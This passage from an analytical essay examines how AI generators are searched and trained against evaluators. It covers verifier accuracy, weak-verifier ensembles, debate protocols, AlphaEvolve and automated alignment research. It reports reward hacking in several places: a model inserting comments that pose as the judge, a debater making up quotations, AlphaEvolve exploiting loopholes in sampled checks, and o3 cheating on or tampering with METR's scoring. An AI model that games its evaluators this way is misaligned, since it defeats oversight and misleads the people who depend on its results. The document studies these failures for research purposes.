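No fixed rule worked everywhere. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on one mathematics test, because the smallest budgets were too small for one of its answers. Never making extra judge calls was close to ideal in mathematics but lost 2.6 points on the science questions. Making nine judge calls for every candidate was never best. Iyengar instead proposes running a small trial on problems with known answers, estimating p, t and f from it, and calculating the best division of the budget. On new problems, this came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. The method requires a reliable way to grade the trial answers, which a company may not have for work such as legal advice or research.

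The formula also implies that the system can stop once the verifier has accepted one candidate, because a second accepted candidate is no more likely to be right than the first. In Iyengar's tests on programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation.

### How much search to buy

These results settle part of the dispute between Turner and Dai. Dai argued that a developer who holds back from search will lose to one who doesn't, and he is right as long as another candidate improves the expected result. Turner argued that an extremely wide search mostly finds the evaluator's errors, which is true when those errors are heavy-tailed. But a competitor can beat its rivals by stopping its search at a better point than they do, without searching every possible plan.

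For a product, the point where search stops depends on who pays for mistakes. Take the company that spends $0.11 per try, is right 2% of the time and can sell a right answer for $400. Assume that its test never rejects a right answer but accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and that each wrong answer it delivers costs it $1,000. One more try at an unsolved problem earns $8 on average and costs $0.11 plus 0.98 × f × $1,000 in expected damages, so it pays only if f is below about 0.8%. If f is 2%, the company loses almost $12 per try on average. If the customer or the public bears the damage instead, the company earns an average of $7.89 per try whatever f is. Competition would then push it to search far beyond the point where search does more harm than good.

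Turner's claim about motives is still mostly untested. The formula treats f as fixed, but an agent that wants high scores would learn which wrong answers pass and propose more of them, which lowers the ceiling even with the same number of candidates. Reddy and Karmakar tried a mild version of this by asking a language model to write code that would win over an AI judge, but this did not raise the judge's scores. Selecting the worst cases from honest attempts opened a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so selection was a bigger danger than intent in that experiment. But the adversary only followed a prompt, and the collapse under training suggests that a model with many chances to learn an evaluator's weaknesses would be better at exploiting them. None of these experiments included a grader-optimizer as intelligent as its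 evaluator, which is the case that worries Turner.

Even without such an agent, widening the search soon helps less than improving the evaluator. With normal errors and r = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 200 adds only 0.12 standard deviations of quality. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 at 100 candidates adds 0.25, as much as going from 100 candidates to about 450. A developer should therefore improve the evaluator first if doing so costs less than 350 extra candidates per request.

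## Whether evaluators can be strengthened as fast as search

A better evaluator may not stay better for long once a generator trains against it. Turner and Shah disagree about whether developers can keep up. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Dai imagined having 5,000 years to judge a plan. He would spend 4,999 of them improving himself and his AI helpers, and would refuse to look at the plan if he still felt unsafe. Turner answered that any grader that wasn't perfectly robust would get hacked. Shah thinks an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent it grades can't exploit its remaining errors. He also expects developers to need tools such as debate whichever kind of agent they build, because giving an agent good values also requires good evaluation.

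Turner pointed out that alignment researchers had failed for more than ten years to find a rule that excludes adversarial plans. A commenter replied that hardly anyone had worked on the problem. Researchers have since tried several ways of strengthening evaluators, mostly on problems with known answers, but only some of them trained a generator against the strengthened evaluator.

### Combining weak verifiers

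Verifiers make different mistakes, so a developer can combine several of them. A plain average works badly because it gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that works out the weights from how often the verifiers agree with one another, using almost no labeled answers.

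A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose verifier i gives the right verdict with probability aᵢ, on right and wrong answers alike, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement of i and j = (1 + cᵢcⱼ) / 2, where cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. If A and B agree on 68% of answers, and each agrees with C on 56%, then A and B are right 80% of the time and C is right 60% of the time, provided all three do better than chance. An "accept" from A should therefore multiply the odds that an answer is right by 4, and one from C by only 1.5. Weaver solves a more general version, in which a verifier may be better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions,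 which it uses to estimate how often the generator is right.

In the main test, the open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Weaver combined 33 open models to choose among the answers.

| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
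| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have brought. It did worse on very hard competition problems, where few of the candidates were correct.

The checking is expensive. Running all the verifiers on 100 answers took about 35 exaFLOPs, or 35 billion billion arithmetic operations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. On graduate-level science questions it kept 98% of Weaver's accuracy at a cost of about 1 exaFLOP, a saving of 97%. (They also give the saving as 99.97%, which doesn't fit these totals.)

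Saad-Falcon and colleagues searched through as many as 1,024 candidates per question, and Weaver kept its lead over the other methods. But they did not train Llama against Weaver, which they leave to future work. Like any vote, Weaver can't correct mistakes that most of its verifiers share, and shared mistakes were common in Iyengar's pool of judges. Weaver even overrates verifiers that share mistakes, because it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A generator trained on the combined score would get its highest rewards for answers that trigger those mistakes.

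### Telling the evaluator more than the generator knows

An evaluator can also do better with information that the generator doesn't have. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls this privileged information. It may be a worked solution, guidelines for judging a particular question, or a description of the picture a question is about. A worked solution is like Wei's answer keys, which make checking easy but exist only for problems somebody has already solved.

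They tested this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with two answers each, where the evaluator must pick the answer that people preferred. Guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, which removed more than half of its mistakes. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as the larger model without guidelines. Gemini wrote the guidelines for some categories from 20 rated answers, and the researchers wrote the rest. In a second test, on questions about pictures, a reference answer helped more than guidelines or a caption.

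Each check costs only a little more, because the evaluator reads a longer prompt. Most of the expense is in preparing the information.

The extra information also did not reduce evaluators' tendency to prefer their own answers. In the picture test, this preference could account for 43% of Gemini Pro's mistakes without the information and 45% with it. This bias matters if a developer trains a model against an evaluator from the same family.

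Zhou, Arnold and colleagues didn't train a generator against these evaluators. Guidelines would probably hold up less well than reference answers under such training. If a guideline favors specific details, a model can learn from its scores to invent them, even though it never sees the guideline. But a wrong number doesn't match the reference answer, however persuasively the model argues for it.

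### Better generators make subtler mistakes

An evaluator can become less reliable as models improve, even if nobody trains against it, because stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, as Pandit's and Iyengar's results suggested. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't merely due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

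To see how this affects selection, suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution, and take invented success rates of 40% for the weak model and 80% for the strong one. Among accepted solutions, 68% of the weak model's and 83% of the strong model's would be correct. The verifier therefore raises accuracy by 28 percentage points for the weak model but only three for the strong one.

A small generator with a good verifier can come close to a larger one. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions to a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5.

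Using a cheaper verifier is a less attractive way to save money. The small Qwen2.5-7B helped about as much as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators, but in those cases neither helped much. On hard problems, verifiers often wrote their own solution, got it wrong, and then rejected a correct answer because it disagreed with theirs. This mistake appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections that the researchers examined on these problems.

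Although none of the 15 models was trained to fool a verifier, a developer who upgrades the generator also has to upgrade the evaluator to keep the benefit of checking.

### Two experts and one judge

A generator's own ability can help strengthen its evaluator if a second copy of the generator looks for flaws in the first one's work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They argued on theoretical grounds that such a judge can settle more questions than one who reads a single proof.

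Suppose the judge can do only polynomial-time computations, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, she can answer the questions in P, and with a proof to check she can confirm a "yes" to any question in NP. If two experts argue against each other over many rounds, and both argue as well as possible, she can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

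A written proof that Black can force a win from some position in Go within 200 moves might have to give Black's reply to every sequence of moves by White. Even with only ten plausible moves for White each time, that would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. In a debate, Alice claims that Black can force a win and plays Black, Bob plays White, and the judge watches one game to see who wins. If Alice's claim is true and she plays perfectly, she wins whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can beat her. Other questions in PSPACE have the same form: is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins?

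The judge in a debate may not have to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any question a debate can settle, the number of bits she needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making the question a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed number of bits.

These theorems assume that debaters never make mistakes and have unlimited computing power. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

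### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the error. Primality testing is the standard example. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit product of two primes is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but to identify the false claim he would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of picking the right range.

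The judge could accept Bob's quick test for this question, but many questions have no such test. She also cannot side with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) has Bob give each claim a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say 99% for every range. Together, his estimates imply that about one claim is false, so he hasn't conceded that the number is prime. Alice can't gain by disputing a particular estimate, because she doesn't know which range contains the factor either. If she hides the flaw again in the next round by splitting a claim into 100 smaller ones, Bob's probability is off by at most one in 10,000.

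The protocol removes the advantage of an argument that confuses both sides equally. It doesn't help if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Its guarantee also requires honest arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates are slightly wrong.

### When a critic helps a judge

Experiments with current models use much simpler debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming task or logic puzzle. A second copy of that model criticized or agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

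The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge's false accept rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with almost no increase in correct answers rejected. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking when it had a critic's output, and accepted the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it tells right from wrong better than the judge does and whether the judge still checks solutions itself.

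Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the improved check needs only one critique and one judgment. People may get more from the arguments than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference from an experiment in which each participant judged a single debate. But people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in a long training run.

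### Training against a judge with a critic

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah trained the proposer to win (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. The judge stayed fixed during training, and they used the answer key only to measure the results.

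In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who argued that the solution was wrong and received the rest of the votes.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by adding comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined while her reward kept rising.

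With Bob, she reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as discerning as before. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

This is good evidence that a weak evaluator can still judge reliably when a stronger model is trained to win its approval, but the setup took some care. In early runs with no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored whether or not they were sound. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, though it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. Wells and colleagues (2026)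 trained debaters on easier problems. Their generator became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Some variations show what the result depends on:

- **The critic has to keep learning.** With a critic that didn't train alongside Alice, the results were similar to the baseline or worse.
- **A weaker judge needs more help.** When the judge could write only 50 words and couldn't reason beforehand, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.
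- **Other formats did worse than the baseline.** Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking. Asking for numbered steps lowered the peak and brought a rapid decline.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up solving the problems about as well as before, presumably because right answers won votes more easily. They call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal.

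Debate adds a critique to every check and also slows training. The team cut the size of each training update to a quarter for stability, and it used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions.

### Checking the critic's claims

Bob could make up quotations without being caught because only the judge checked what he said. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the critic make one claim that an outside tool can test. If the generator writes a biography, the critic names the fact most likely to be wrong, and the tool compares it with Wikipedia. If the generator writes a program, the critic proposes an input on which it should fail, and the tool tests the program on that input. The critic earns a reward for exposing a real error, and the generator earns one when the critic fails.

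This works because an answer that meets the requirement it is most likely to fail will meet the others too. A good enough critic finds that requirement, so the tool only has to test that one. Training an eight-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies took about 77,000 checks this way, compared with 439,000 for a method that checks every fact. The model was also slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of its stated facts correct instead of 86.7%.

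Wu and colleagues then tested whether the critic has to keep learning. When the critic stayed fixed, the share of its proposed program tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. When it trained along with the generator, the share stayed above 39%. The difference can't be explained by generators improving and leaving fewer errors to find, because the generator paired with the trained critic improved more. In the biography task, a generator paired with a fixed critic became harder to fault partly by stating fewer facts, including fewer correct ones.

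The method needs a reliable tool. When the researchers replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones, the generator became slightly worse than before training. So this kind of critic reduces the work of checking where a trustworthy spot check exists, as in the earlier proposal that AI systems search software for flaws and people confirm the reports, but it can't supply a spot check for a research plan.

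### Answers written to be checked

A developer can also train the generator to write answers that a weak evaluator can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with a "prover–verifier game" on grade-school mathematics. A large model learned to write solutions that a small verifier would accept, correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds, and the game repeated. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately. However, the large model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. Elasky and colleagues point out that the game aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which is not the same as a true conclusion.

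For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs written in ordinary prose, along with a second checker to confirm that the reported flaws were real. It then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as a reward. DeepSeek also rewarded this model for assessing its own proofs honestly, which encouraged it to repair flaws before submitting. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computation to check each new one many times, and retrained the verifier on the results. With a large search, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

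In both projects, the generator trained against the verifier, and retraining let the verifier keep up. The retraining relied on mathematics problems with known answers in one project and on expert-marked proofs in the other. Alignment researchers, however, often disagree about what the labels should be.

### An attacker with a fixed target

These results fit Shah's standard better than Turner's. The evaluators were far from perfect, but some still resisted exploitation by generators trained to score well on them. However, a critic or verifier trained alongside a generator is exposed only to the attacks that generator tries.

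Leike's example of superhuman Go programs that lose to simple exploits gives reason for caution. One such program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. FAR AI then trained a program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. In 2023 FAR AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They would count it as solved even if some errors remained, as long as nobody could exploit them to cause a catastrophe, so even Shah's more modest standard may be hard to meet.

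Kenton and colleagues played Alice and Bob against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training, and saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. A harder test would be to freeze the finished critic and the judge, then train a new Alice solely to beat them. Developers may unintentionally run something close to this test. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for a developer to use its previous model as the judge when training the next one, which gives the new model a whole training run to find weaknesses in a fixed judge.

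## What developers have built and what the market rewards

Dai predicted that competition would pull developers toward systems that search hard against an evaluator. By December 2026, developers had built many such systems. Some choose among candidates at run time, and others were trained with an evaluator's scores as rewards. No major developer appears to have set out to build a grader-optimizer, but some have trained models that occasionally behave like one.

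### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches at run time. It rewrites computer programs to raise a score, so it can work on any problem whose solution is a program or something a program can produce. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
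2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to one of them. A fast Gemini model supplies many proposals, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, and the loop repeats.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. It can therefore use slow checks, up to about 100 hours of computing for one candidate. Users can also put quick tests first, so that only promising candidates reach the slow ones.

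AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. A computer can confirm the new method exactly by comparing 4,096 coefficients. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

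Google DeepMind (2025) also reported gains from using AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers, in chip design and in training the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, AlphaEvolve made an important kind of matrix multiplication 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues wrote that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid the language model's incorrect suggestions. This is true of the multiplication method, which can be checked exactly. But in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions.

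One source of loopholes was checking a condition at only some points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them. A function chosen at random would rarely be negative only between the test points, but a search will find such functions if going below zero raises the score.

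Even without a loophole, the search sometimes drifted toward trivial solutions, so the mathematicians had to design evaluators that discouraged them. They also found that graded scores sometimes worked better than all-or-nothing ones, as Wei's fifth condition suggests. When they wanted an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting touching pairs.

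For a few problems, the mathematicians used a sequence of increasingly strict evaluators. AlphaEvolve looked for a construction that worked for many prime numbers, which doesn't prove that it works for all of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof for a harder version of the problem was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

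Reports differ on how much human work a good evaluator takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. Practice may explain part of the difference, since Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at using the system. They also say that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) counts designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as part of the mathematicians' job.

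These users had good reason to fix a weak evaluator. A function that is positive only at the tested points is useless to a mathematician, and a faulty scheduling program would cost Google money. Google Cloud has offered AlphaEvolve to customers in a private preview, where each customer defines the evaluator and so bears much of the loss if it is weak. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that developers will build strong search, but we can learn little from it about what they do when somebody else bears the loss.

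### Parallel search in a chatbot

Google's Deep Think is also a product. Google has described it as exploring many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them before it answers. Unlike in best-of-N selection, the final answer need not match any one candidate. Customers can also use it on questions they have no evaluator for, because the model relies on its own judgment.

That makes Deep Think more widely useful than AlphaEvolve, but it also makes selection errors harder to notice. An AlphaEvolve user can read and rerun the evaluator's code, while someone who asks Deep Think for a business plan sees a finished answer and can't easily tell whether the model discarded a better one. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* adds that Google trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques, using data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The product combines search at run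 time with a model already trained against evaluators.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI developers have also applied this kind of search to safety research. Leike had suggested starting with problems that researchers can measure, and Chen and colleagues chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and privacy violations. Their automated researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce each problem in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

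Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents saw one another's results on a leaderboard.

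The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The evaluator combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero overall, even though its arithmetic mean would be 60%. This made it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

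For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. They value the agents mainly as a cheap source of promising methods, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher costs $150.

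However, the evaluator could miss substantial damage to a model's other abilities. It rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it used only 200 to 300 questions for each, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported runs, which is unlikely to be noise, and in five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. This could happen without the agents intending it, because the score rewarded safety and ignored smaller losses elsewhere.

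Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent had tested the same method again to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The reviewer that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents treated as acceptable.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what a developer would want from automated research, since the agent is helping to train a stronger successor. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement.

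Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project with a single target. Nine agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

Other groups have had a harder time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. When told to raise a score, the models sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. The metrics also often failed to measure what mattered to the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying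 to sabotage the work.

Leike thought automated alignment research could work despite a large alignment tax, and a developer can discard 1,600 methods to find ten good ones. But the developer also wants to release its next model, and it can do so sooner if the evaluator misses a flaw.

### What a model keeps from its training

Customers never see most of the evaluators used to reward a model during training, because the finished model works without them. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a training environment.

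A model keeps the habits it learned from an evaluator after the evaluator is removed. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that several models gamed its tests by exploiting scoring errors or tampering with the scoring. The models earned no reward for their scores on these tests, so METR takes their behavior as evidence that they had learned in training that cheating is rewarded.

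An exploitable evaluator used in training can do harm long after training ends. If a developer uses an evaluator only for run-time search, they can fix it and soon get better answers. If a flaw in the evaluator has already shaped a model, the developer also has to retrain the model, and may not know which behaviors to look for.

### Has anyone built a grader-optimizer?

Developers advertise models that do what users want, and none of the systems above was designed to pursue only a score. AlphaEvolve's loop comes close because it keeps whatever scores well, but it is a fixed procedure that can't plan to deceive anyone. The language model inside it can plan, but it only proposes changes to code. Chen's agents had a score to raise and rules about how to raise it, and they followed the rules most of the time.

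A developer might still produce a grader-optimizer by accident. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Shah, who now leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, thinks the natural prediction is that current training teaches models to grab short-term reward. He doesn't expect deceptive AI with long-term aims by default, partly because developers train on tasks that last a week at most.

METR observed such a habit of cheating in o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. After o3 had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so it wasn't cheating because it had misunderstood the task. On another task, METR told o3 that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

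These results don't show that o3 was mainly aiming for a high score. METR suggests that a model might treat the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Outside a few tasks, o3 also did most of its work honestly, which a true grader-optimizer would do only when honesty was the easiest way to score well. Turner's prediction that a grader-optimizer would get steadily better at attacking its evaluator therefore remains untested.

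### Why weak evaluators might sell

Competition could favor exploitable evaluators if hardening them costs more than it earns. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theoretical model of an economy in which this becomes common. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge make work cheaper to produce with AI, but checking it stays expensive because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that firms will find it "privately rational" to use unverified systems for tasks that are cheap to automate and expensive to check.

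A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an answer is bad with probability q, and a check costs v and catches a share d of bad answers. A bad answer that gets through does damage D, and the seller bears a share b of it. The seller gains from checking if

v < q × d × b × D

while society as a whole gains if v < q × d × D. Suppose 5% of answers are bad, a check catches 80% of them, and each one does $10,000 of damage. Checking an answer then prevents $400 of damage on average. A seller that bears a tenth of the damage saves only $40, so it will skip a $100 check that is worth making for society. It would start checking if it had to bear a quarter of the damage.

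Better models don't necessarily solve this. If only 0.5% of answers are bad, a check prevents $40 of damage on average, and skipping it may be reasonable. But companies tend to give better models bigger jobs. If a mistake in a bigger job does $100,000 of damage, a check is again worth $400 to society and $40 to the seller. The bigger job probably also takes longer to check.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Firms may then use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut" that produces false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. The judges in Iyengar's pool often accepted the same wrong answers, which supports this worry. In debate training,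 however, a critic from the same model kept a weak judge reliable, which gives some reason for hope.

The theory fits some of what companies do. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that AI now writes more code than people can review, and that the code often ships anyway. Catalini and colleagues also note that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. A more reassuring explanation for that pattern is that buyers were being careful. The model by Catalini and colleagues shows how unchecked AI could become profitable, but it doesn't measure how often firms choose it.

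Benchmarks may add to the pressure, because a buyer can compare published scores in minutes, while trying several models on real work takes much longer. A developer can therefore gain from a higher score even if the model's work is no better. The day after Google unveiled Gemini 4, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported impressive benchmark scores alongside complaints about the model's real-world performance. Google rejected the complaints. If they were right, the benchmarks overstated how well the model works in practice. But the complaints appeared within a day, whereas buyers can overlook a defect like the missing hose on Wentworth's air conditioner for years.

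### Why buyers might punish them

METR says developers have a commercial reason to fix models that game their tasks, because this behavior harms users. Software companies use the same model thousands of times, so they have many chances to notice it.

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 tasks a month, the model cheats on 0.7% of them, and the customer notices one case in ten. The chance of noticing at least one in the first month is

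1 − (1 − 0.007 × 0.1)^1000 ≈ 50%

After six months, the chance is about 98%. If the customer notices only one case in 1,000, it is 4%. Repeat buying therefore puts strong pressure on developers to fix obvious failures and hardly any to fix subtle ones.

The cheating that METR saw in 2025 was mostly obvious. The models' output described what they were doing. Their programs usually failed in ways a user could see at a glance, and a market should correct that kind of failure.

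Sellers could also compete by accepting responsibility for mistakes. In the formula, a company that promises to pay for all the damage raises b to 1, so its interest in checking matches society's. Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and told Murray that companies that can understand and underwrite the risks will profit. But Catalini and colleagues don't expect markets to achieve this on their own. They want governments to make firms liable for serious harm and to treat the tools for checking AI as a public good.

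They also describe ways to make oversight easier or its failure less harmful. Better monitoring tools would let an expert check more work in the same time, and practice with AI could train new experts. Developers could also build systems that act cautiously when nobody can check them. A cautious system might lose sales to a less cautious one, so this remedy depends most on customers or regulators demanding it.

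### How often models game their evaluators

Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of harder tasks in AI research, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%.

| Measured by | System | Setting | How often it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
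| METR | o3 | All HCAST tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3 | RE-Bench | About 30% of runs |
| METR | o3 | One RE-Bench task | Every run |
| METR | o3 | A task presented as real scientific research | 14 of 20 runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten alignment failures | 2.4% of methods, or 0.8% without the repeated tests |

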